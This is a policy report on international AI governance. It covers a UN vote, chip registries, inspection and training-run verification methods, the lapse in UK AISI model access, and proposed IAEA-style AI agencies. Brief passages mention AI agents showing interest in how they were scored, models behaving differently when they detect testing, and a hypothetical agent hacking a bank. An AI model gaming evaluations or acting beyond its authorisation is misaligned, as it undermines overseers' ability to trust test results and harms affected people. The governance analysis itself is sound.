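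The draft, which 79 countries backed and 57 opposed, supported the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, both of which already existed, and affirmed the UN's role in discussing non-military AI. It did not propose an inspectorate, so the vote doesn't show how many countries favour global control of AI. Many of the countries that opposed the draft had voted for the Panel's members in February.

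Their stated objections were mostly about UN procedure. Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before governments had properly discussed it. Britain objected to the lack of consensus. Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, said its concerns were mainly procedural. Norway also voted against the draft, although its prime minister had helped launch the Call for Control two months earlier. China and India, which had not signed the Call, supported the Russian draft. A country's vote in November therefore doesn't reliably show whether it would accept inspectors.

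Governments also disagreed about the draft's substance. Russia's deputy ambassador said it aimed to prevent a few companies and states from monopolising AI, and to help developing countries gain access to it. The United States complained that it favoured particular technologies and approaches. Western governments may also have been reluctant to support anything Russia wrote during its war in Ukraine. Russia itself had said, through its UN ambassador, that it saw no reason for further restrictions on military AI, according to the Russian news site 72news.ru.

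The committee needed only a simple majority, but many of an AI body's decisions would require more. Under the OPCW Conference's rule, a proposal needs support from two-thirds of the countries that vote for or against it. With 136 such votes, the draft would have needed 91 in favor and fallen 12 short.

Several countries fit neither camp. Mexico voted in favour but asked others to respect the mandates the General Assembly had already given the Panel and the Dialogue. Zambia abstained because nobody had secured the money for poorer countries to take a meaningful part in the next Dialogue.

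### Few builders, many affected

Zambia's complaint is about legitimacy. In Bridgetown, Guterres said power was moving from states to "a small number of companies and persons", and that two countries held most of the capacity to turn AI into weapons. An agreement between those two could cover most frontier development, but other countries that suffer when something goes wrong would have no say in it.

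Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, asked what would happen if an AI laboratory's agent hacked a bank in her country. She thought the laboratory should pay. She also wanted her government's purchase of any system to include the right to switch it off. Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people and little power to make a large foreign company accept either demand, so it has more to gain from common rules than the United States does.

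Wider representation could also improve safety tests. Vukosi Marivate, a South African member of the Scientific Panel, pointed out that models perform much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles. A safeguard that reliably blocks a dangerous request in English might fail in one of these languages, and a testing programme run by a few rich countries could miss the failure.

But taking part in talks is of limited use to a government with no experts to send. Guterres said that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a discussion of AI governance. High-income countries have about 500 teams that respond to computer incidents, while low-income countries have six, according to Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*. A poor country that agreed to report AI break-ins within days might therefore not detect them.

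Developing countries have therefore asked for resources as well as votes. Cuba told the Second Committee that developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI and setting its rules. Governments have discussed sharing AI chips among the countries of a region. The UN already supports a network of 27 training centres, and Guterres has proposed a fund with about $3 billion in initial pledges. That is more than four times what the Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund will have for 2027–2029, but the Bridgetown declaration named no donors.

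A bargain like the one that helped bring China and India into the ozone treaty would be harder to arrange on AI. Many developing countries want computing power most, and the United States controls exports of the most advanced chips, which are American designs. The government most opposed to a global AI body would therefore have to approve much of what that body could offer.

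## What inspectors could check about AI development

Most plans for an AI treaty would have inspectors count AI chips, the same chips that many developing countries want. Chips are easier to track than models because a company can copy a model and send it abroad over the internet, but it has to put 10,000 chips in a building. Inspectors would also need to know where the chips are, what they are computing, and whether the resulting model meets a safety standard. The methods for locating chips are fairly good, but the methods for checking what they compute are unfinished, and nobody has a reliable way to show that a model is safe.

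### Why most proposals start with chips

Training a frontier model is hard to hide because it takes many chips, a long time and a lot of electricity. A chip with a top speed of 10¹⁵ operations per second may manage only 4 × 10¹⁴ useful ones, because it spends much of its time waiting for data. At that rate, a training run of 10²⁶ floating-point operations (FLOP) takes 10,000 chips about 290 days, or 100,000 chips about 29 days. Even the 10,000-chip site needs about 10 megawatts of electricity, enough for thousands of homes.

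The chips also come from very few suppliers. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the finest circuits. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all the most advanced processors, and three companies make the fast memory they need. An inspectorate could therefore track new chips from a few factories. Chips bought before a treaty took effect would be harder to trace. The eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared focus on monitoring known chips, with much less on finding hidden ones.

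*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware-based methods by how close they are to use. A "near-term" method needs engineering work but no fundamental research, while one that "requires R&D" is plausible but has no working prototype. The ratings are one researcher's judgement of published work, and chip makers or intelligence agencies may have got further in secret.

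| Method | What it would tell inspectors | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Site inspections | Whether declared chips are present | Deployable now |
| Electricity data | Where large sites are | Deployable now for a rough search |
| Chip registry | Who owns each chip and where it should be | Near-term |
| Timed replies from chips | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
| Classifying workloads | Whether a site is training AI | Deployable now if the operator cooperates |
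| Recomputing samples of a training run | Whether the run was as declared | Requires R&D |
| Metering inside the chip | How many operations it has performed | Requires R&D |

Ansari found that the methods a treaty would need most are mostly the least developed. Site inspections are an important exception.

### Locating declared chips

A chip registry would resemble the declarations that governments submit to the OPCW. Every advanced chip has a serial number, and the newest also contain a secret digital key that can prove the chip's identity. The manufacturer would enter each chip in the registry, and every later owner would report selling, moving or disposing of it. Inspectors could then compare the entries with factory output and customs records.

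Inspectors would also have to visit the sites that hold the chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) describes how American officials who enforce limits on chip exports could do this, and treaty inspectors could follow the same steps. The operator first sends a list of serial numbers and a map of its racks. Inspectors then choose chips at random, check them against the list, photograph them and report any discrepancies. The sample can be small. If 5% of the listed chips are missing, a random sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them.

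Inspectors cannot rely on labels alone. In 2026 American prosecutors charged three men linked to Super Micro, a server manufacturer, with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The prosecutors alleged that non-working replicas stood in for the missing servers during an inspection. Avellar and Grunewald therefore want inspectors to confirm that the equipment runs.

They rate site inspections as highly effective but expensive, and would keep them for the riskiest cases. They rate video inspections as cheaper but only moderately effective, partly because AI can now produce convincing fake video. A less familiar option is to ask the owner to hand over a particular chip at short notice. This would disrupt a data centre very little, since operators already replace faulty chips. One American supercomputing centre replaced about 0.45% of its 1,056 chips a year. Avellar and Grunewald propose that owners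 send the chip to a nearby American embassy or consulate within 24 to 48 hours. That suits American export controls, but a treaty that included China would need a neutral place.

Inspectors could also locate a chip by timing its replies. A server at a known location sends the chip a message, and the chip signs its reply with a secret key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds can be at most 1,000 kilometres away. That would show that a chip near a server in Singapore is not in mainland China.

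This technique has advanced quickly. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) considered it highly feasible but two to four years away. Avellar and Grunewald now think it would take about one year and cost under $1 million for the software and up to $12.5 million a year for the servers. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, is developing its own version. In March 2026, a committee of the US House of Representatives unanimously approved a bill that would require location checks on exported chips. The method works only once a chip is installed and connected, so it cannot track chips on a ship or in a warehouse.

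### Finding sites that nobody declared

In the 1980s, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, focused on what governments had declared and missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme. It later began using a much wider range of information about each country.

Satellites can help inspectors find large AI data centres because these sites need unusual amounts of cooling. A site with 10,000 chips could fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres, and few other buildings that small have large cooling towers. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a test in which an image-recognition program found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. At 1,000 chips, the cooling equipment looks much like that of a hospital or supermarket. The 10-megawatt limit comes from that one small test, and intelligence agencies may be able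 to find smaller sites.

Electricity records have a similar limit. A utility can easily identify a customer that uses 10 megawatts day and night, but that customer may be a paper mill or a cryptocurrency mine. Inspectors would also have many more sites to check if they included smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, and 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Ansari found no published study of how often power data would lead inspectors to mistake another activity for AI training.

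Sales records can narrow the search. Epoch AI, a research group, has traced about 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It has located only about 15% of the total, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace all but roughly a million of the remaining chips to their owners. A million chips would be enough for about a hundred runs like the 10,000-chip example, though chips without a known owner are not necessarily hidden. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that inspectors could not fully rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, although a site near the upper end would be difficult to hide.

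Employees can report things that no satellite would detect, such as a false declaration or a suppressed test result. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) consider whistleblower programmes ready to use because they need no new technology. If 100 people know about a secret site and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is about 63%. But a government that hides a site can choose loyal staff and punish anyone who talks, so Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these programmes unclear.

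### Checking what the chips compute

Cloud companies already record how many chips each customer uses and for how long, because they bill for it. Software can also recognise AI training from a site's power and network use. Ansari cites 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but that result comes from cooperative sites. Nobody has systematically tested the software against an operator who wants to mislead it.

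Baker and colleagues suggest auditing computing much as accountants audit money. The operator declares everything its chips did, and inspectors check whether this adds up to what the chips could have done. In 30 days, 10,000 chips at the rate used above can perform about 10²⁵ useful operations. If the declared work comes to 8 × 10²⁴, about a fifth of the capacity is unexplained. The chips may have been idle, or they may have run something undeclared. Power meters could help inspectors tell which, but researchers have yet to work out how to match power readings to particular workloads.

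Inspectors would also need to know that the declared work is genuine. For a training run, they could recompute samples of it:

1. Before training starts, the developer records its data, code and settings.
2. During training, it regularly saves a snapshot of the model and sends inspectors a hash of each one. A hash is a short code that would change if anyone altered the snapshot, but it does not reveal the contents.
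3. Afterwards, inspectors choose a few stretches of the run at random. A computer that both sides trust starts from the snapshot at the beginning of each stretch, repeats the training steps with the same data, and checks whether it arrives at the next snapshot.

Rerunning a thousandth of a 10²⁶-operation training run takes 10²³ operations, which 1,000 chips could perform in about three days. A complete rerun would take as much computation as the original and might still be inconclusive, because two runs that start from different random numbers produce different but equally valid models, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains.

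Even short stretches can come out slightly differently when rerun, because computers round numbers. A computer that keeps only three digits would round 100 + 0.4 to 100, and adding another 0.4 would give 100 again. If it added the two small numbers first, it would get 0.8, and 100.8 rounds to 101. Different chips add numbers in different orders, so an honest developer could appear to have cheated.

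*Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) describes how three Nvidia chip designs round numbers and in what order they add them. With these details, an ordinary processor can exactly reproduce the chips' matrix multiplications, the main operation in training. That removes an important source of false accusations, because small numerical differences between processors could otherwise look like cheating. But ordinary processors are far slower than AI chips, and nobody has yet shown that inspectors could check a whole frontier training run this way.

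Another proposal would record all data entering and leaving a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a network tap, a device on the cables between a data centre and the outside world. The tap sends inspectors only a hash of the traffic, while the operator keeps the data. Inspectors can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to send the matching data to a secure facility, where computers check it without showing it to the inspectors. This serves the same purpose as managed access at a chemical plant.

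Inspectors would need to check only a small share of the traffic. If a fraction *p* of the records is false, *k* random checks have a 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ chance of finding at least one false record. When one record in a thousand is false, 3,200 checks give a 96% chance, however many records there are.

The design also avoids an argument over who supplies the equipment. Simple optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the device sends to inspectors, so neither side has to trust the other's processors. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. The device could give investigators a record of outside traffic that does not depend on a company's own logs, but it would not find hidden data centres or determine whether the declared work is allowed.

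The most direct method would be a meter inside each chip that counts its operations. Nvidia's H100 chip already has such counters, but the company designed them to find faults, not to resist tampering. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop secure meters, and that it would take another four years to get enough of the new chips into use. On that schedule, inspectors could not rely on the meters until about 2032 at the earliest. By then, new chip factories and new ways of training may have weakened the position of the few manufacturers that could install them.

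### Judging the model

Even if inspectors know exactly how a company trained its model, they still have to decide whether it is acceptable. Testers usually judge this by giving the model dangerous tasks in a controlled setting, such as breaking into a practice network, often with the product's safeguards switched off. They then compare its success rate with a limit.

A successful test proves that a model has an ability, but a failed test is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. If a model succeeds in 1% of attempts, testers who try 50 times have about a 60% chance of seeing no successes. Someone who later runs it 1,000 times will almost certainly see at least one. Testers may also have less time and weaker tools than a determined user. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested, which is a real concern given the July agents' interest in how they were scored.

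Baker and colleagues treat this problem as separate from verification. Even if inspectors proved that a model scored below an agreed limit, the limit itself could be wrong. A treaty body would therefore need to keep improving its tests as well as running them.

A hash of the weights could help testers confirm that they have the model the company uses, but only if inspectors can be sure which copy is running. That again requires access to the data centre.

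Containment is easier to inspect than capability. An engineer can check whether a test computer has a route to the internet without knowing how capable the model is. On 13 October 2026, around 400 scientists, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to set containment standards and keep a registry of serious incidents, CNA reported. They also want developers to keep frontier models cut off from outside networks at first. Yann LeCun, another leading AI researcher, did not sign and has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures. Containment inspections could be useful even if he is right, because they look for engineering failures.

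### What happens to a fixed threshold

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared would forbid training runs that use more than a specified amount of compute. The limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

Better training methods would weaken any of these limits. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computing needed to train a language model to a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. If that pace continues, a capability that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today will take about an eighth as much in two years.

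| Years from now | Training compute for the same capability | Chips for a 290-day run | Approximate power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ FLOP | 10,000 | 10 megawatts |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 3,300 | 3.3 megawatts |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 1,100 | 1.1 megawatts |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 370 | 0.4 megawatts |

After two years, this run would fall below a threshold still set at 10²⁶ FLOP by a factor of nine. The site would also be too small for satellites to find reliably. The parties could lower the threshold every year, perhaps by a vote like the one the Montreal Protocol allows for adjustments. But each reduction would cover more companies and universities and give inspectors more sites to visit.

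A fixed threshold can also become too broad. Ansari reports that the computing used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. If that continues, a leading developer that uses 10²⁶ FLOP today will use 1.6 × 10²⁷ in two years. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then cover many models well behind the frontier while missing equally capable models trained with less computing. A single computing threshold therefore cannot both keep up with the frontier and mark a constant level of danger.

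Checks on registered chips would hold up better, because inspectors can monitor a known chip in the same way whether the threshold is high or low. The cost does rise as more owners come under the rules. The search for undeclared sites is affected most, because every improvement in training makes the smallest site that matters harder to detect.

### Dispersed training, later gains and open weights

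The search would become harder still if developers no longer needed all their chips in one place. According to Ansari, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters over ordinary internet connections between continents. Those models are far smaller than the leading ones, and it is unclear whether models trained this way can keep up. If they can, inspectors will have to rely more on chip records and less on looking for large buildings.

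A model can also become more capable after its main training run. Fine-tuning, or further training on a narrower set of examples, typically takes less than 1% of the computing used in the main run. For a model trained with 10²⁶ operations, 1% is about three days' work for 10,000 chips. Giving a model better tools, or more time to work on each problem, can improve its results without any further training. A limit on training compute covers few of these improvements, so a model that passed its tests before release may need testing again a few months later.

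Developers of open-weight models publish the weights for anyone to download, run and modify. After that, neither the developer nor an inspectorate can recall the model or make users install a correction, so inspectors would have to check the model before publication. Publication does, however, let outside testers examine the model without asking anyone's permission.

### Testing by consent

The leading American companies keep most of their best models' weights secret, so testers need their permission. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body founded in 2023, routinely tests such models before release, with the companies taking part voluntarily. In September 2026, it became clear that the American government could also obstruct this testing.

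That month AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, acknowledged in a letter to a parliamentary committee that the institute had not had access to Anthropic's latest model, Claude Mythos 5.1. Anthropic said the model was available only to a set of American organisations, according to Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that Anthropic had twice declined within a month to submit a model to AISI.

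The reason emerged on 24 September. CNA's *White House asks OpenAI, Anthropic to hold models from British testers* relayed a Politico story that the White House had asked the two companies to keep new models from British testers until the American government had reviewed them. Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency* reported that a British official had confirmed the request.

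The American government said it wanted to secure its own systems first. This is plausible, because a model that is good at finding software flaws could endanger American networks if it leaked from a foreign laboratory before anyone had fixed those flaws. The transparency-security trade-off therefore applies even between close allies. AISI did not lose all access, since it had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release, but it could not choose which models to examine.

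The block did not last long. On 11 October, The Business Times' *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models* cited a Telegraph report that the Trump administration had dropped its request. Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, had lobbied for the change, according to LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests*. The same week, Trump's new AI task force said developers must report security incidents involving their models, so the administration may be growing more open to some outside checks.

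Britain got its access back through friendly relations with the US government. An inspectorate with Chinese or Russian staff could not count on such relations, so it would need a right of access under both the treaty and American law, as OPCW inspectors have for chemical plants.

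## Proposed AI agencies and how they would work

Britain's testers lost access to some American models because one government asked two companies to withhold them. Most proposals for a global AI body try to avoid this weakness by borrowing from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors have a legal right to enter nuclear sites in most countries. The agency opened in Vienna in 1957 to promote civilian nuclear power and check that countries did not use it as cover for making weapons. Its inspection powers took about four decades to reach their present form, which suggests that an AI version could also take a long time to develop.

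### How the IAEA checks nuclear material

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) requires every party without nuclear weapons to conclude a safeguards agreement with the IAEA. Each government declares its nuclear material and the sites that hold it. Inspectors count and weigh the material, take samples, and install seals and cameras to detect whether anyone moves it between visits.

Much of this is bookkeeping. If a plant starts the year with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 50 and ships out 40, it should have 110 left. If inspectors measure only 101, the plant has to explain the missing nine. The IAEA treats eight kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb.

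After the International Atomic Energy Agency missed Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme, it drafted an Additional Protocol in 1997. Countries can choose whether to accept it. In those that do, inspectors can visit a wider range of places, including undeclared ones, at 24 hours' notice and test surfaces for traces of uranium.

The IAEA's Board of Governors, which has 35 member countries, decides by simple majority whether a government has broken its safeguards agreement, and no country has a veto. The Board can then cut off technical help and report the case to the UN Security Council, where five countries have a veto.

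The NPT does not require the five countries it recognises as nuclear powers to accept inspections, though they have volunteered some civilian sites. An AI agency that copied this arrangement would inspect countries without frontier developers, while the United States and China would be largely exempt.

### What inspectors found in Iran

In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235, the form used in reactor fuel and, at about 90%, in bombs. In 2009 American, British and French leaders exposed a second secret plant, at Fordow. Inspectors had found neither plant on their own, but they were very effective once inside. In early 2023 they detected particles at Fordow enriched to 83.7%, well above the 60% maximum Iran had declared.

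The IAEA's Board found Iran in breach in 2005 and reported it to the Security Council in 2006. The Council imposed sanctions. *Do We Want an "IAEA for AI"?* (Wasil, 2024) credits them with bringing Iran to negotiate. Under a 2015 deal, Iran limited its enrichment and accepted much closer inspection in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, although the IAEA had repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began exceeding them a year later and restricted inspectors' access from 2021. The agency could report each step but could not make either government return to the deal.

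On 12 June 2025, the Board again found Iran in breach, by 19 votes to 3 with 11 abstentions. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States later bombed three nuclear sites. At the time, Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%. By the agency's measure, about 42 kilograms is enough for one bomb if enriched further, so Iran had enough for ten. Iran suspended cooperation in July, accusing the agency of helping to prepare the attack. In February 2026, when the United States and Israel attacked again, inspectors still could not verify where the uranium was.

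The 2015 deal with Iran included a way around the Security Council veto. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not block the sanctions' return. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China refused to recognise them, and Iran still kept inspectors away from the bombed sites.

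An AI treaty could reverse the veto in the same way, by making benefits lapse unless members voted to continue them. However, Russia and China accepted this procedure for Iran, whereas the United States and China would have to accept it for themselves. Wasil draws a more hopeful lesson from the case, that an AI agreement need not last forever. It might only need to hold while researchers learn to control advanced systems, which could take 10, 30 or 50 years.

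### The body Sam Altman reportedly prefers

In May 2023, OpenAI proposed an international authority for AI modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). It would inspect the most capable systems, require audits, test whether the systems met safety standards and restrict their use, according to Quartz's *OpenAI sees the IAEA as the future model for regulating AI*. Less capable systems would need no licence. Quartz doubted that the IAEA was a reassuring model, since North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors and budget cuts had made it harder for the agency to keep up with inspections.

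OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, returned to the idea in October 2026. The News International's *Sam Altman outlines 3 AI endgames, including one company dominating all rivals* relayed a report by The Information that he had described three possible outcomes to his staff and favoured an IAEA-like body. This body would audit the most powerful systems before release and control the world's use of computing power, according to Infobae's *Sam Altman advierte que la carrera por la IA podría terminar con una sola empresa con todo el poder* (2026). OpenAI plans to decide within a year which outcome to promote formally. Altman's preference is not a promise of restraint, since he also reportedly told staff that the company must not fall behind its competitors.

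In another of Altman's scenarios, the leading laboratories would merge into one organisation modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory. Its members would no longer race each other, but Wasil points out that governments would still have to ban similar work elsewhere and detect violations. A "CERN for AI" would therefore also need inspectors. In the remaining scenario, which Altman called "terrible", one company gains enough power to cut its rivals off from AI chips.

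### Certifying governments instead of companies

Trager (2023) and 11 co-authors proposed an International AI Organization that would check whether each country's regulator applied agreed standards and certify the countries that passed. It would not inspect companies. In Trager, Kreps and Harack's summary, *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, a few governments would start the organisation and agree on the standards. One standard would require members to ban imports of goods that incorporate AI from uncertified countries, and another could ban exports of AI chips to them.

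The scheme is modeled on the UN agencies for aviation and shipping and on the Financial Action Task Force, which lists countries with weak controls on money laundering. The United States does not let a country's airlines add American routes if that country's aviation regulator falls below international standards, even if a particular airline is safe. This gives airlines a reason to press their own government for better regulation.

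This arrangement would expose few secrets, because international staff would examine laws, budgets and enforcement records, while national officials would handle anything to do with model weights. But a regulator that looks good in such a review can still miss a dangerous product. American aviation regulators, among the world's most respected, approved the Boeing 737 MAX after leaving much of the safety work to Boeing. Two of the planes crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. With AI, one government could similarly trust a company too much and put many other countries at risk.

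The proposal by Trager and his co-authors excludes AI that states build for military or intelligence purposes. They thought that civilian AI was ahead, that governments could regulate it sooner, and that arms control would take too long. The exclusion makes an agreement easier to reach, but a government could avoid the rules by moving a project into its defence ministry. The summary also leaves the founding members to decide the voting rules and the content of the standards.

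### A ban led by the United States and China

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, believes that AI much smarter than humans would probably cause human extinction if companies built it with current methods. Its staff wrote a complete draft treaty to prevent this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). They argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify stopping, and that governments have to act early because nobody can predict a model's abilities before training it.

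| Activity | Rule in the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Training with up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approval and monitoring |
| Training with more than 10²⁴ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| Further training of an existing model with more than 10²³ FLOP | Forbidden, apart from approved exceptions |
| More computing power in one cluster than 16 Nvidia H100 chips | Only in monitored facilities |

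The upper limit is low, at about a quarter of the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025. The chip limit is meant to make secret training too slow to be useful. Sixteen H100s can perform at most about 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second, so they would need two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ operations.

Better training methods would make both limits less effective, as they would any fixed limit. Scher and colleagues estimate that these methods improve threefold each year. At that rate, the limit of 16 chips would have to fall to about five after one year and two after two years. After three years, even a single chip would be too many. The draft therefore restricts research that would make AI more capable or cheaper to train, as well as research into more efficient chips. Inspectors would interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organisations.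 Scher and colleagues think this is manageable because the leading AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

The United States and China would initially form the treaty's Executive Council. The Council would appoint the head of a technical body, fund the body and be able to veto its decisions. Inspectors from both countries would have to attend and approve any training run in the middle range, wherever it took place. For example, a Canadian start-up with a fairly modest model would need signatures from both an American and a Chinese official. Other countries might reasonably question whether they should accept this arrangement.

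The draft borrows challenge inspections from the Chemical Weapons Convention but makes them easier to block. The draft's Executive Council must approve them by consensus, so either the United States or China could apparently block an inspection of itself. An accused government cannot do that alone under the convention. Scher and colleagues rely instead on the United States and China watching each other with their own satellites and spies, much as the United States and the Soviet Union did.

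The proposal for an AI treaty cites a precedent for limits on size, a 1974 treaty that capped American and Soviet underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. It also suggests a way to include Taiwan, which makes most of the world's AI chips but could not easily join a treaty with China. Taiwan is not a party to the NPT, yet it accepts IAEA inspections under an agreement with the agency and the United States. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk on the draft treaty, the speaker warned that such precedents show only that governments have done similar things before, not that the AI treaty would be normal.

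Penalties would start with diplomatic pressure and sanctions, and governments could then "disrupt" a dangerous project by other means. The draft's main text does not specify how far governments could go or exactly when the ban would end. Its writers acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist and suggest starting with transparency measures.

Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes a similar system that relies more on hardware. Chips would report their computing directly to an international agency, which could lower the limit on computing as training methods improved. Countries that stayed out would lose access to advanced chips, and members could receive technical support, a bargain similar to the NPT's.

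### Rules on containment, process and warning

Other proposals would let development continue but control how companies go about it. The law professors Martin and Kelly argue in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 18 November 2026) that rules can constrain how developers build and release frontier models in ways that outsiders can verify and audit. This avoids having to decide how dangerous a finished model is. An auditor can more easily establish whether a company completed a required test before release than whether the test would have revealed every danger.

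In October, roughly 400 scientists called for a body with an even narrower subject, the containment of models that can attack computers and incidents involving them. They wanted its incident registry to become public eventually. According to CNA, the signatories came from 34 countries and considered voluntary commitments inadequate. They asked developers to adopt strict containment without waiting for governments to create the body. A few days earlier, the EU's technology commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, had said that the AI Act was sufficient to deal with rogue systems. It may be sufficient for companies that operate in Europe, but it gives Australia no right to a warning from a company in San Francisco.

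The registry has a precedent at the IAEA, which runs a centre that passes on information in nuclear emergencies and arranges help for countries that ask for it. The scientists wanted independent oversight of containment, but CNA's account does not mention who would carry it out or what would happen to a company that hid an incident.

Governments could also agree to disclose large training runs without limiting what they train. War on the Rocks' *Proving the Negative* examines a possible agreement in which the United States and China would each declare any training run above a certain size in advance and let the other monitor it. The country in the lead would give up less than under a limit, since it would not have to slow down. But if it expects even a short lead to become permanent, it will not want to reveal its plans.

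| Design | Who joins | Main rule | Who inspects | Who decides | After a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IAEA | Most states | Civilian nuclear material must not go into weapons | International inspectors | 35-country Board | Loss of technical help; referral to the Security Council |
| International AI Organization | A few states at first | National regulators must meet common standards | National regulators, which the organisation assesses | Founding members set the rules | Loss of certificate and trade |
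| Superintelligence ban | United States, China and as many others as possible | No training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Technical body, with American and Chinese inspectors | United States and China, by consensus | Sanctions, then disruption |
| Containment body | Open | Strict isolation and incident reports | Independent overseers | Open | Open |
| Warning agreement | United States and China | Declare large training runs | Each country monitors the other | Both governments | Open |

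### Where the nuclear comparison misleads

Minval Politika's Russian version of a *Foreign Affairs* essay argues that people who use nuclear institutions as a model for governing AI exaggerate how well those institutions have worked. It also points out that nuclear material is much easier to track than the ingredients of AI. States built nuclear weapons and kept them under tight control, whereas competing companies build most advanced AI and sell it to almost every industry.

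AI also differs from nuclear weapons in what happens once it is developed. A government normally keeps a bomb in a guarded store, but an AI company makes money by letting millions of people use its product. War on the Rocks' *The Manhattan Project Mindset* notes that most of the feared harm would come after release, when some users turn a model to malicious ends. The IAEA has no experience with anything similar, because no nuclear programme ends with a public release.

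Nuclear diplomacy began after the public had seen the destruction of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, while the AI incidents of 2026 did little lasting damage. The *Foreign Affairs* essay expresses doubt that these incidents are enough to sustain political pressure for oversight. PYMNTS reported in *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) that by late October more than 30 political leaders had backed the Call for Control, which calls for an international AI agency. The United States and China, however, were not among its first supporters.

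Some of these objections apply more to certain designs than to the comparison itself. A treaty that concentrates on chips, for example, uses the part of nuclear safeguards that best fits AI. The history of test bans is also useful because it includes a failure. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Inspections mattered because instruments could not always tell a test from an earthquake. *Proving the Negative*, published by War on the Rocks, explains that no scientist could determine which number was right, because each government was making a political choice about how much doubt to accept. They never agreed on a number, and that year's treaty did not cover underground tests. Negotiators on AI would face the same choice about hidden data centres.

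### One agency or several

In 2011, the political scientists Robert Keohane and David Victor described climate policy as a "regime complex", a set of overlapping institutions with none in overall charge. They thought this could work better than one comprehensive treaty. Different groups of countries can cooperate on different problems at different speeds, and if one effort fails, the others continue.

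A regime complex for AI, meaning a set of overlapping institutions with no single one in charge, already exists in outline. The EU regulates companies, Britain tests models, the UN's Panel assesses evidence, and the United States and China have a channel for incidents. None of them had to wait for the others. A new body that needed everyone's agreement might have taken ten years and produced outdated rules, designed for the chatbots of 2023.

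Peter Cihon, Matthijs Maas and Luke Kemp compared a single AI agency with several separate bodies in *Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?* (2020). A single agency would have more political weight, avoid duplicated work, and make it harder for governments to take a dispute to whichever body suited them best. But it could be slow and hard to reform, and it would struggle to combine strict rules with wide membership. They concluded that a well-designed agency could help, but that getting stuck with a bad one might be worse than having several bodies.

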